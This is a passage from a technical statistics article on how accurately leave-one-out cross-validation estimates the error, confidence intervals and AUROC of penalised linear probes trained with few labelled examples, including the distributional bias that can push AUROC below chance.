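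Rahnama Rad and colleagues handle this by comparing both probes with a third one, trained without either example. The third probe's losses on examples 1 and 2 are independent once the other n − 2 examples are fixed, so their covariance adds nothing to the variance. Replacing the third probe with the two actual probes changes each term slightly. The product of one change with the other example's original term also averages to zero, so only the product of the two changes remains. Each change has a mean square of at most B/n, so their product adds at most B/n to the variance.

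The first sum therefore has a variance of at most (V + B)/n, and the second has a mean square of at most B/n. Combining these bounds gives $C_v/n$.

### A correct rate with a useless constant

The paper tests the rate in two simulations with independent Gaussian features and 100 synthetic datasets for each size. One uses squared error with an elastic-net penalty and ten times as many features as examples. The other uses ridge-penalised logistic regression with as many features as examples.

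| Loss | n | p | Measured mean squared gap | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 40 | 400 | 0.0156 | not computed |
| Squared error | 200 | 2,000 | 0.0028 | not computed |
| Logistic | 100 | 100 | 0.0136 | 63.12 |
| Logistic | 500 | 500 | 0.0026 | 12.62 |
| Logistic | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0.0012 | 5.74 |

On a log-log plot of the gap against n, the fitted slopes were −1.03 for squared error and −1.00 for logistic loss, each with a standard error of 0.04. A slope of −1 corresponds to a rate of 1/n. No estimator that averages n losses should be expected to do better, because an average of n independent losses has variance proportional to 1/n.

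The bound shrinks at the right rate as the number of examples grows, but its constant is far too large. In the logistic simulation with 100 examples, the typical gap was $\sqrt{0.0136}$, or about 0.12. That is noticeable but tolerable, since a probe that always predicts a probability of one half has a logistic loss of 0.69. The bound of 63 on the squared gap permits a typical gap of 7.9. At every sample size in the simulation, the bound is roughly 5,000 times the measured squared gap. The bound would need about 650,000 examples to guarantee a typical gap of 0.1 in this setting, while the simulation suggests that about 130 are enough.

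The printed bounds also contain small numerical errors. The paper's own formula gives a bound of 65 at n = p = 100, and correcting a missing factor of two in its limit on the length of the weights raises this to 66. The choice of constants has a larger effect. The paper sets $c_0$ and $c_1$ to 2 for the logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds 1. Using 1 for both lowers the bound to about 5, which is still several hundred times the measured value.

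Neither simulation closely resembles a typical probe. The logistic simulation has no more features than examples. The other, which does have more, uses a strong penalty. Its ridge part is equivalent to λ = 0.25 for features of variance 1/p, about a thousand times the default for a probe with 4,096 features.

### The penalty in probe units

The theorem, like Rahnama Rad and Maleki's bound on ALO, applies to features with a variance of about 1/p. Standardised features have variance one, so a penalty on them must be divided by p. This is because dividing each standardised feature by √p and multiplying each weight by √p leaves all scores unchanged but multiplies the squared length of the weights by p.

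On standardised features, scikit-learn's C is 1/λ, so the theorem's penalty is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{Cp}$$

A probe with 4,096 features and the default C = 1 has λ = 1/4,096. If a paper averages the loss over examples, λ is the reported penalty multiplied by n/p.

For logistic regression with a ridge penalty and Gaussian features, the paper sets $c_0 = c_1 = 2$ and ν = λ and shows that V is at most $6 + 5\rho n/(p\lambda)$. With n = 100, p = 4,096, C = 1 and ρ = 1, the bound on the mean squared gap is about 260,000. This corresponds to a typical gap of about 500, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

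More labels barely improve this number. When the penalty is weak, B is much larger than V and the bound is close to

$$\frac{4B}{n} = \frac{64\rho^2}{p\lambda^2} = 64\,\rho^2 C^2 p$$

The number of examples cancels out of the main term because the proof does not use the curvature that the data add. At a fixed p and λ, extra examples therefore reduce only the small remaining terms. The 1/n rate appears only when p grows with n and the theorem's λ stays fixed. On standardised features, this means the penalty must grow in proportion to p.

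A stronger penalty lowers the bound considerably because the bound depends on the square of C. At C = 0.001, the published formula gives 0.38 for the same probe. Using the correct slope limit of 1 reduces this further, as does a tighter limit on V. The logistic loss equals log 2 at a score of zero for either label and changes no faster than the score, so V is at most the mean squared score on new examples, which is at most $2\rho n \log 2/(p\lambda)$. Together, these two changes reduce the bound to 0.019, or a typical gap of at most 0.14. A strongly penalised probe on independent features can therefore have a meaningful guarantee with only 100 examples.

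Independent features are the best case, because ρ is at least 1 for standardised features and larger when they are correlated. If a single direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance of 4,096 features, ρ is about 410 and the main term of the bound is about 168,000 (410²) times as large as for independent features. One factor of ρ can be removed, because the proof uses it only to bound the mean squared length of an activation, which is exactly 1 for standardised features in the theorem's scaling. The main term is then about 410 times as large, which is still enough to make the guarantee at C = 0.001 useless.

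### Worst-case slopes and actual slopes

Most of the excess in the bound of 260,000 comes from assuming the steepest possible loss at every training example. The proof requires the slope $\ell'_i$ only at examples in the probe's own training set, and a weakly penalised probe fits those so well that the slope is nearly zero. The large bound therefore does not mean that leave-one-out fails for weakly penalised probes.

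In the earlier case of 100 examples with balanced coin-flip labels, 4,096 independent standardised features and C = 1, different activations are nearly at right angles, so each example's training score comes mostly from its own contribution to the weights. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero then makes the score roughly 4,096 times the size of the slope, which holds when the score is about 6.4 and the slope is about 0.0016. With $c_0 = 0.0016$ and $c_1 = 1$, the bound falls from 260,000 to about 0.05, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.2.

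A direct calculation gives an even smaller typical gap, about 0.07. The weight vector has a length of about 1, so scores on new examples have a standard deviation of about 1, and held-out losses have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the losses were independent, an average of 100 of them would have a standard error of 0.05. They are not independent, because the inner product of two activations affects both of their held-out scores in the same way. This roughly doubles the variance of the average, which raises the typical gap from 0.05 to about 0.07.

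These figures depend on the features being independent. If two training examples have similar activations but different labels, the probe cannot easily fit both, and their slopes stay large. A researcher can compute the slopes of a real probe and use their root mean square in place of $c_0$ in the formula. The result will be far more informative than the worst case, but it is only an estimate, because the theorem averages over datasets and one dataset provides only one sample of the slopes.

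### Classification error

Most researchers report a probe's accuracy or AUROC, and Theorem 1, like the theorems on ALO, covers neither. A more general theorem allows measures of error that jump, as classification error does. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) considers any training method whose result does not depend on the order of the examples. If the loss never exceeds B and removing one training example changes the loss on a new example by at most ε on average, then the mean squared gap is at most

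$$\frac{B^2}{n} + 6B\varepsilon$$

Here B is the upper limit on the loss, unrelated to the B in Theorem 1. For classification error, B equals 1, and ε is the probability that leaving out one training example changes the prediction on a new example. With 100 examples and an ε of 0.1%, the bound is 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most 13 percentage points. With an ε of 1%, the bound is 0.07, which corresponds to at most 26 points.

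Unlike ρ, the flip probability is easy to estimate. A flipped prediction changes the classification loss from zero to one or back, whatever the true label is, so the estimate needs no new labels. The researcher can refit the probe without each training example in turn and count how many predictions change on unlabelled texts from the same population.

This more general bound shrinks more slowly as n grows. If removing an example shifts new scores by an amount of order 1/√n, it flips a share of predictions of about the same order, so the bound on the squared gap shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Theorem 1 has the faster rate because small changes appear in its proof only as products with each other, whereas here ε is multiplied by the largest possible loss.

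For ridge regression, the residuals also put an upper limit on the classification error. *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022) extends leave-one-out and GCV from the mean squared error to the whole distribution of errors. With labels of ±1, a ridge probe misclassifies an example only if the example's residual is at least 1 in absolute value, so the error rate is at most the share of residuals that large. The limit can be loose, because a positive example with a score of 3 has a residual of −2 even though the probe classifies it correctly.

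### Penalties with kinks

Theorem 1 assumes a smooth penalty, so it does not cover sparse probes. In *Theoretical Analysis of Leave-one-out Cross Validation*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2024) prove the same 1/n rate for penalties with kinks, including the lasso (which penalises the absolute size of the weights) combined with a ridge term. They replace the penalty with a smooth approximation, bound the gap for the smooth problem, and let the approximation approach the original penalty. Their theorem also allows constraints on the weights, such as requiring them all to be positive.

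The extension needs stronger assumptions about the features. They must be Gaussian, although the paper describes generalizing to other thin-tailed features as straightforward. All eigenvalues of their covariance must also be of order 1/p, whereas Theorem 1 limits only the largest. This rules out directions in which activations barely vary, which Theorem 1 allows. The paper gives no explicit value for the constant.

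The ridge term must have positive weight, so the guarantee does not cover the pure lasso. The lasso's leave-one-out estimate can still be computed quickly at the size of a typical probe. In *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso*, Burn (2025) computes the exact estimate for every penalty strength at once. This took about 3.4 seconds on a dataset of 71 bacterial samples, each with 4,088 gene measurements. At the penalty strength with the lowest estimated error, the model used only 20 genes.

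Rahnama Rad and colleagues point out that ALO estimates the out-of-sample error at nearly the same rate as exact leave-one-out, because the two differ by order 1/√n up to logarithms. For sparse penalties, Lin and colleagues warn that the constants in their bound may grow without limit as the ridge term shrinks to zero. An automated system built on Gemini 4 found the original proof of that bound, and a Lean check covers the main theorem. The dependence on the ridge term is therefore a limitation of the proof method and probably not an error in the proof.

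### Early stopping in place of a penalty

Some researchers train probes without a penalty and stop the optimiser after a fixed number of steps. Stopping early keeps the weights small, much as a ridge penalty does. For squared error, Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that leave-one-out converges to the true error at every step of training at once. They also prove that GCV fails at almost every stopping time, even with independent Gaussian features and a correct linear model. In a simulation with 6,000 features and 3,000 examples, leave-one-out stayed close to the true error throughout training, while GCV ended up far from it.

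GCV fails because gradient descent fits different directions at different speeds. Along each eigenvector of $K = XX^\top$, the training residual shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. After long training, almost all of the residual lies along the slowest direction. GCV divides the mean squared residual by the square of the average shrinkage factor. When one direction dominates, its squared shrinkage factor is divided by n in the numerator and by n² in the denominator, so it cancels and leaves a factor of n. For coin-flip labels of ±1, GCV therefore approaches a value that averages n. With 100 examples and several thousand independent features, the GCV estimate of mean squared error would eventually be about 100 when the true value is near 1.

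Ridge regression avoids this problem. Its residual along each direction shrinks by the factor λ/(s + λ), where s is that direction's eigenvalue. As λ approaches zero, these factors all fall in proportion to λ, which cancels from the GCV ratio, so GCV approaches a finite value.

The exact leverage shortcut also fails under early stopping. It works for ridge regression because adding the removed example back, with its held-out prediction as the label, leaves the refitted weights unchanged. With gradient descent, the added example would affect every earlier step, because the weights had not yet reached their final values. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani give an exact formula that accounts for all steps, but retraining is simpler for a hundred examples. Each of the n refits must use the same step sizes and number of steps as the full fit.

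Their positive result has weaker conditions than their negative one. The features can be correlated and need only have thin tails, and the relationship between features and labels can be nonlinear. However, the label must be a function of the features and some thin-tailed noise, and it must change gradually as they change. Taken literally, this excludes labels of ±1, which jump between the two values. The theorem also covers only squared error, while probes stopped early are more often logistic. It is good evidence that leave-one-out is compatible with early stopping, and a strong reason not to use GCV for a probe stopped early.

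### Vanishing penalties

As λ approaches zero, the bound in Theorem 1 grows without limit. For logistic regression on separable data, this reflects a real problem, because no finite weights minimise the unpenalised loss. But when features outnumber examples in ridge regression, the weights approach the shortest vector that fits every label exactly, and leave-one-out can still estimate that vector's error.

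*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proved that the leave-one-out estimate converges over ranges of λ that exclude zero. Patil, Wei and colleagues, in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, later included zero and even slightly negative penalties. A negative penalty can make sense because K has only positive eigenvalues when the activations are in general position, so K + λI stays invertible when λ is just below zero. Their result covers both GCV and leave-one-out, for any feature covariance. It holds over the whole range of λ at once, which matters for tuning. It assumes that the labels follow a linear model with a weight vector of bounded length.

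Labels of ±1 are not linear in the activations. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026), which again covers zero and negative penalties, allows a departure from linearity only if it vanishes as the sample grows. There is usually no reason to expect that for a probe on binary labels. Other consistency results for ridge regression with GCV require only that the labels have bounded moments, which ±1 labels always do.

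All of these results for vanishing penalties concern squared error, and they show only that the gap goes to zero, without giving a usable bound at a given sample size. A researcher who intends to rely on leave-one-out is therefore safer with a weakly penalised ridge probe than with a weakly penalised logistic one. For logistic probes, the existing guarantees favour a penalty much stronger than the default.

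## How far off is the estimate with 50, 100 or 500 examples?

With 100 labelled examples and a true error rate of 10%, the leave-one-out error rate has a standard error of three percentage points if the held-out predictions are independent. The standard error rises to five points if the predictions are as dependent as those in a simulation with 1,000 features and 90 examples in *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021).

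### The binomial approximation

A held-out prediction is either right or wrong. If the n predictions were independent and each had a probability e of being wrong, the number of errors would follow a binomial distribution and the error rate would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

This depends on e, which is unknown, so Bates and colleagues compute confidence intervals for error rates on a transformed scale. The 95% interval runs from $\sin^2(\theta - 0.98/\sqrt{n})$ to $\sin^2(\theta + 0.98/\sqrt{n})$, where θ is the inverse sine of the square root of the estimated error rate.

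| Predictions tested | Standard error at a true error of 10% | 95% interval around an estimate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 1.0% to 26.5% |
| 40 | 4.7 points | 2.8% to 21.1% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 3.3% to 19.7% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.9% to 16.6% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 7.5% to 12.8% |

The first row applies when a researcher splits 100 labels into 80 for training and 20 for testing. Leave-one-out uses all 100 for testing, which cuts the standard error from 6.7 points to 3.0.

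The formula fails when the probe makes no held-out errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A classifier with a true error rate of 3% gets all 100 of 100 independent predictions right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 examples only rules out error rates above roughly 3%.

For error rates within one class, n is the number of examples in that class. If 10 of the 100 examples are positive and the probe correctly classifies 80% of positives in the population, the estimate of that 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

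### Dependence between held-out predictions

The n refitted probes share almost all their training data, so their errors are not independent. If r is the average correlation between the errors on two different examples, the variance of the leave-one-out error rate is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\,r\right]$$

Even a tiny correlation between examples matters because there are so many pairs. With n = 100, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 3.0 points to 4.2.

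The held-out errors do not reveal r, because a positive correlation shifts all of them up or down together, and in a single dataset this looks the same as a higher or lower true error rate. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that the variance of k-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator based on a single run. Repeating k-fold with new random splits does not help. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) point out in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that the spread between repeats measures only the effect of the splitting, not the effect of which examples were drawn. Leave-one-out has only one possible split, so repeating it gives the same answer every time.

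In simple cases r can be calculated. One such case is the earlier example of 100 balanced coin-flip labels and 4,096 independent features, this time with a ridge probe that has no intercept. The inner products between activations give the probe's held-out errors a correlation of about 0.0064, which raises the variance by 64% and the standard error from 5.0 points to 6.4.

The correction is smaller when the activations carry a real signal. Suppose each activation is the example's label times a fixed vector, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance one in each of the 4,096 features. Suppose also that the probe's weights are the sum of the training activations, each multiplied by its label. Ridge regression approaches this direction under a very strong penalty. If the fixed vector has length 3.0, a probe trained on 100 balanced examples has a 10% error rate, and the standard error of leave-one-out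 is about 3.5 percentage points instead of 3.0.

The simulation by Bates and colleagues shows a larger effect. They fitted sparse logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 independent features, only four of which affected the label, and estimated the error rate with ten-fold cross-validation. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. That corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.02. Sparse probes may be especially prone to this because removing a few examples can change which features they use.

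The problem was much smaller in the same paper's test on real data. The task was to tell corn from oats using 174 radar and optical measurements, with error rates of about 10%. Intervals meant to miss the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 14% of the time with 50 examples and 12% with 100. A researcher who wants a cautious interval for a probe can multiply the binomial standard error by 1.6. For an estimate of 10% on 100 examples, the 95% interval then runs from 2.7% to 21.2%.

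Bates and colleagues also estimate the correct interval width from the data. They set aside one fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare that estimate with the average loss on the fold they set aside. The squared difference between the two includes both the squared error of cross-validation and the sampling noise of the test fold. They estimate the noise separately, subtract it, and average over about 200 random splits. In the simulation with 90 examples, the intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones and missed 13% of the time. The method needs about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation, but took only about ten seconds in that simulation. They call it nested cross-validation, a name that more often means repeating every tuning choice inside each training fold.

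### Do the central limit theorems cover a probe?

The binomial formula can be correct in large samples even though the predictions are dependent. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved a central limit theorem that applies to leave-one-out estimates of classification error. Under its conditions, the leave-one-out error rate is approximately normal around the average true error of the n refitted probes. For classification error, the variance estimate they proved consistent is exactly the binomial one.

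Their condition for leave-one-out limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss on a new example. The mean square of this change must be much smaller than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance, across new examples, of the loss averaged over all possible training sets. (The theorem first subtracts the average change over all new examples, which makes little difference here.) For classification error, the mean square is the share of predictions that flip.

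The two cases above fail this condition by a wide margin. In the model with a 10% error rate, replacing one of the 100 training examples flips about 1.8% of predictions, while σ²/n is 0.006%. With coin-flip labels, replacing one example flips 4.5% of predictions, and σ² is zero because every new example has an average error of one half. Collecting more examples does not help if the number of features grows with them, because the share of flipped predictions then shrinks as 1/√n and the condition requires it to shrink faster than 1/n.

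Smooth losses come closer to meeting the central limit theorem's condition. The proof by Rahnama Rad and colleagues limits the mean squared effect of one example to order 1/n, but the theorem requires it to be of smaller order than 1/n.

Bayle and colleagues give a weaker condition for a fixed number of folds, such as ten. Probes trained on different samples must have almost the same loss on almost every new example, apart from a constant shift. A probe with far more features than examples usually fails this condition too. In the model with a 10% error rate, when one probe misclassifies a new example, a second probe trained on 100 other examples misclassifies it only about one time in six. A researcher can check for such disagreement by training two probes on separate halves of the data and comparing their predictions on unlabelled texts.

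Other limit theorems have similar restrictions. Austern and Zhou's earlier theorem requires stronger stability than Bayle and colleagues' does, and Zou and colleagues describe it as a low-dimensional result. O'Connell and Speiser prove a theorem that allows much of the variance to come from joint effects of several examples. This is promising for probes because with coin-flip labels all of the variance comes from joint effects. But an interval also needs an estimate of that variance, and O'Connell and Speiser leave practical estimators for complex methods to future work.

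All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the model with a 10% error rate, the binomial standard error is only about 15% too small, even though the condition is far from met. The experiments by Bayle and colleagues provide little evidence about probes, because they used 700 to 11,000 examples and deliberately stable settings with strong penalties. In those experiments, the intervals had close to nominal coverage, and leave-one-out and ten-fold cross-validation gave nearly identical intervals.

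Only one of the earlier bounds on the gap between the leave-one-out estimate and the true error covers classification error. It comes from *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* and is loose. With 100 coin-flip labels, removing one example flips about 3.2% of predictions, so the bound allows a typical gap of 45 percentage points, while the direct calculation gives 6.4.

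### This probe or the average probe

Bates and colleagues found that, for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of all models trained on samples of the same size, rather than the error of the particular model trained. A researcher comparing layers or training methods may care more about that average, but one who plans to deploy a probe wants to know the error of that probe.

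Their argument uses the classical fact that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the fitted weights are independent of the training residuals once the features are fixed. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its weights, while the leave-one-out estimate depends only on the residuals, because each held-out residual is a training residual divided by one minus the leverage. The estimate therefore contains no information about whether this fit is better or worse than others with the same features. When n and p grow together with n larger than p, the correlation between the estimate and the true error of the fitted model goes to zero.

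The argument fails when features outnumber examples. It requires an estimate that stays the same when any linear function of the features is added to the labels. If p is at least n and the activations are in general position, every set of labels is a linear function of the features, so such an estimate could not depend on the labels, but the leave-one-out estimate does.

A ridge penalty also weakens the result when examples outnumber features. In a simulation with 20 features, Bates and colleagues found a correlation of up to 15% between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the fitted ridge model. The correlation was highest under strong penalties.

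For probes, the distinction has little practical effect. In the model with a 10% error rate, the true errors of probes trained on different samples of 100 examples vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The leave-one-out estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is far larger than the difference between the two targets. Where the theorem by Rahnama Rad and colleagues applies, leave-one-out is also a consistent estimate of the error of the one fitted probe.

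### Leave-one-out, k-fold and held-out sets at the same labelling cost

The same model lets us compare the common ways to use 100 labels. The final probe, trained on all 100, has a true error of 10.0%.

| Method | Training examples per probe | Average estimate | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 10.1% | 3.0 points |
| Ten folds | 90 | 11.0% | 3.1 points |
| Five folds | 80 | 12.1% | 3.3 points |
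| 80/20 split | 80 | 12.1% | 7.3 points |

Burn quotes a formula by Burman for the bias of k-fold cross-validation when the number of features is fixed. In this formula, the bias is proportional to 1/(n(k − 1)), where n is the number of examples and k is the number of folds. Five-fold therefore has 2.25 times the bias of ten-fold, and with 100 examples, leave-one-out has one eleventh the bias of ten-fold. The table follows the same pattern.

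The bias of k-fold cross-validation does not shrink with more examples if the number of features grows in proportion to them. In the model, the bias depends only on the ratio of features to examples, so with 5,000 examples and 204,800 features, five-fold cross-validation would still overstate the error by 2.1 points. The binomial standard error would be below half a point, much smaller than the bias.

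In a simulation by Rahnama Rad and colleagues with 2,000 features and 500 examples, cross-validation with three to seven folds overstated the error. Bates and colleagues also found that ten folds overstated the error rate, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, in their simulations of sparse logistic regression with 1,000 features.

O'Connell and Speiser show that textbooks are generally wrong to warn that leave-one-out's low bias comes with high variance because its training sets overlap so much. In k-fold cross-validation, every example is tested once and has the same total share in training whatever the number of folds, so the main part of the variance does not depend on k. The rest includes noise from randomly assigning examples to folds, which leave-one-out does not have. Leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any number of folds if the variance that remains after averaging over all possible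 splits does not rise with the size of the training sets. The paper's simulations confirmed this ordering for squared error with 250 examples, but with only two features.

Probes that have learned very little can be an exception. With 100 examples labelled by coin flip, leave-one-out and a single run of ten-fold cross-validation both have a standard error of 6.4 points, but averaging ten-fold cross-validation over many random splits lowers it to about 5.7. Averaging helps because such a probe's predictions depend heavily on which examples it trained on. This could justify using repeated ten-fold cross-validation to test whether a probe has learned anything, since the smaller training sets cause no bias when the labels are coin flips.

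The advantage of a held-out set is that its predictions are independent once the probe is fixed, so the binomial formula applies without correction. This is true only if the researcher deploys the probe trained on 80 of the 100 examples, which in the model has an error of 12.1% instead of 10.0%. If the researcher retrains on all 100, the held-out estimate has the same bias as five-fold cross-validation and more than twice the standard error. In the crop data, intervals from an 80/20 split were about twice as wide as those from ten-fold cross-validation, but still missed the true error 35% of the time with 50 examples and 19% with 100.

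In the model, a separate test set would need about 75 labels, on top of the 100 used for training, to match the precision of leave-one-out. If you can collect those extra labels, the separate test set is the better choice, because its standard error does not depend on assumptions about the probe.

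## Why can leave-one-out score a useless probe below chance?

Holding out an example moves the average label of the remaining examples away from that example's label. A probe that has learned nothing from the activations still fits this average through its intercept, so it gives held-out positives slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. The effect on average loss is tiny, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fall to zero.

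### One example's worth of imbalance

With 20 positives and 20 negatives, holding out a positive leaves 19 positives among 39 training examples, a share of 48.7%. Holding out a negative leaves 20 among 39, or 51.3%. Under a very strong ridge penalty, a logistic probe has weights close to zero, and its unpenalised intercept makes it predict about the share of positives in its training set for every text. All 20 positives therefore get a held-out probability of about 0.487, and all 20 negatives get about 0.513. Every positive ranks below every negative, so the AUROC of the pooled scores is 0, although a probe that gives every text the same score has a true AUROC of 0.5.

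With labels of ±1 and an average label of $\bar{y}$, the average without example i is

$$\bar{y}_{-i} = \frac{n\bar{y} - y_i}{n-1}$$

With labels of ±1, the average training label is 2/(n − 1) lower when the held-out example is positive than when it is negative. Across the n refits, its correlation with the held-out label is exactly −1, whatever the features are. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. They show that, because of this bias, a rule that ignores the features and outputs the negative of the average training label gets an AUROC of 1 on any dataset.

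ALO has the same problem because it approximates the same held-out scores. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias* that a one-step approximation of this kind was the only cross-validation for AUROC built into the logistic regression procedure of SAS, a widely used statistics package.

### Random data and benchmark datasets

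Austin and colleagues generated random features and random labels, of which 10% to 90% were positive, and evaluated several classifiers with leave-one-out. Ridge-penalised logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48, because their predictions were farther from the average label. Logistic regression's mean AUROC fell from 0.48 at the weakest penalty to exactly 0 at all of the strong ones.

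They also took 49 classification datasets from a public repository and cut each to 50 examples. The median AUROC of penalised logistic regression was 0.74 under leave-one-out and 0.81 under a rebalanced version that removes the bias. The true AUROC on these datasets is unknown, so the higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. But leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0 on several of them, while the rebalanced version never went below 0.4. The two methods agreed on easy datasets, where the features outweigh the intercept. On four published biomedical models, which already predicted fairly well, rebalancing added only 0.005 to 0.021.

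### The size of the bias with more features than examples

The random-data simulations used 20 features and at least 250 examples, the opposite of a typical probe. For a ridge probe with thousands of independent features, the bias can be calculated. The held-out score is the average training label plus a part that comes from the features. With balanced labels that have nothing to do with the activations, the feature part averages zero in both classes, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{mp}/(p+\lambda)$, where m = n − 1. Comparing this spread with the shift of 2/m gives

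$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(p+\lambda)}{m\sqrt{mp}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 standardised features, leave-one-out would on average give these AUROCs to a worthless probe:

| Ridge penalty λ | 40 examples | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 40,960 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
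| 409,600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

A strongly penalised logistic probe behaves like a ridge probe with four times the penalty, because the logistic loss has a curvature of 1/4 at a score of zero. The strongest penalty in scikit-learn's default search, C = 0.0001, is therefore close to the third row.

The bias also appears in experiments with more features than examples, though it may be smaller for real data. In *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) trained linear support vector machines, which are close relatives of logistic probes, on 98 breast cancer samples with 5,952 gene measurements each. Leave-one-out underestimated AUROC on the real labels and gave values below 0.5 when they shuffled the labels. With 50 samples, however, the bias on the real labels was well below the standard error of about 0.07. Correlated features, such as gene measurements,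 spread the scores more widely under a strong penalty, so the table probably overstates the bias for real activations.

Austin and colleagues also simulated data with a real signal, using 1 to 200 features and 20 to 100 examples. The bias was statistically significant at every size and grew as the signal weakened.

In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) tested ridge regression on 30 examples with either 10 or 1,000 features and reported the bias for low-dimensional data. How their software handled the intercept may matter here. Some programs treat the intercept as an extra feature that always equals one and penalise its weight like any other. The shift then shrinks to 2/(p + λ), and its ratio to the spread of the scores is only $2/\sqrt{mp}$. For 40 examples and 4,096 features, that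 ratio is 0.005 at any penalty, and the AUROC of a worthless probe is 0.5 to two decimal places.

The earlier calculations with coin-flip labels avoided the bias because those probes had no intercept. Dropping the intercept does not always prevent the bias, since a large average shared across the activations can act as an intercept.

### Rankings suffer and average losses barely do

In the example with 20 positives and 20 negatives, the constant probe has a leave-one-out log loss of log(39/19), or 0.719, and a true loss of log 2, or 0.693. With 100 examples, the difference falls from 0.026 to 0.010, which is small compared with the typical gap of 0.12 that Rahnama Rad and colleagues measured in their logistic simulation of that size. Geroldinger and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with five features and 50 or 100 examples. Leave-one-out was nearly unbiased for the Brier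 score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, but it underestimated the AUROC of ridge-penalised logistic regression by up to 0.274. Without the penalty, the bias in that worst case was only about a quarter as large.

Leave-one-out can bias classification error as badly as AUROC when the classes are exactly balanced. The constant probe predicts the majority class of its training set, which is always the opposite of the held-out label, so its leave-one-out error rate is 100%. With 4,096 independent features, 40 examples and λ = 1, a useless ridge probe would have a leave-one-out error rate of about 60%. With 10% positives, the constant probe no longer has this problem, because removing one example does not change the majority class. Weighting the classes to count equally can bring the bias back. Parker and colleagues found biased accuracy at every class ratio when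 they computed the weights once from the whole dataset.

None of this contradicts the consistency theorems, which concern the average loss over examples drawn independently. A dataset with exactly 20 of each class is not such a sample. If the labels are independent coin flips, the class counts vary, and the leave-one-out loss of a constant probe is too high on balanced datasets and too low on very unbalanced ones. Averaged over datasets, it equals the expected loss of a probe trained on n − 1 examples.

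AUROC depends only on how pairs of examples are ranked, so it is not an average of one loss per example. In the pooled version, each pair compares a positive's score from one refit with a negative's score from another. A shift of order 1/n in the scores has a negligible effect on any smooth loss, but it determines the ranking whenever the features move the scores by less than that.

Even for AUROC, the bias disappears in the limit that the theorems consider, where n, p and λ grow in proportion, because the shift in the scores shrinks as 1/n while their spread stays the same. If the number of examples, the number of features and the penalty are all ten times larger, the AUROC of 0.43 in the table rises to 0.49.

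### The pull towards weak penalties

The bias grows with the penalty, so a researcher who picks λ by its leave-one-out AUROC will tend to pick a penalty that is too weak. In the earlier model of a probe with a 10% error rate, which has 100 examples and 4,096 features, the true AUROC is about 0.96 at every penalty, because the penalty changes the length of the weight vector but hardly changes its direction. With an unpenalised intercept, the leave-one-out estimate would be 0.96 at λ = 1, 0.95 at λ = 4,096, 0.81 at λ = 40,960 and 0 at λ = 409,600, so even a good probe can score below chance.

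Austin and colleagues saw this bias in real data when they used immune-cell measurements to predict which melanoma patients would have complications from immunotherapy. The best AUROC was 0.817 with ordinary leave-one-out, at penalty strengths between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², and 0.845 with the rebalanced version, at strengths between 10² and 10⁵. Nested cross-validation did not remove the bias. On random data, AUROC stayed below 0.5 whenever the outer loop was ordinary leave-one-out, even with five-fold cross-validation inside it. Choosing the penalty strength by log loss avoids most of this problem, though tuning has other hazards.

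### Three remedies

**Rebalanced leave-one-out** removes one more example from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out example, so that every refit has the same class counts. Parker and colleagues proposed this as balanced leave-one-out, and Austin and colleagues later developed it for any type of model and extended it to regression. On random data, their rebalanced estimates averaged 0.50 across a wide range of penalties. The method still needs only n refits, but the random choice adds some noise. When positives are rare, it also removes a large share of them from training. With five positives, every refit that holds out a negative must also drop a positive, which leaves four.

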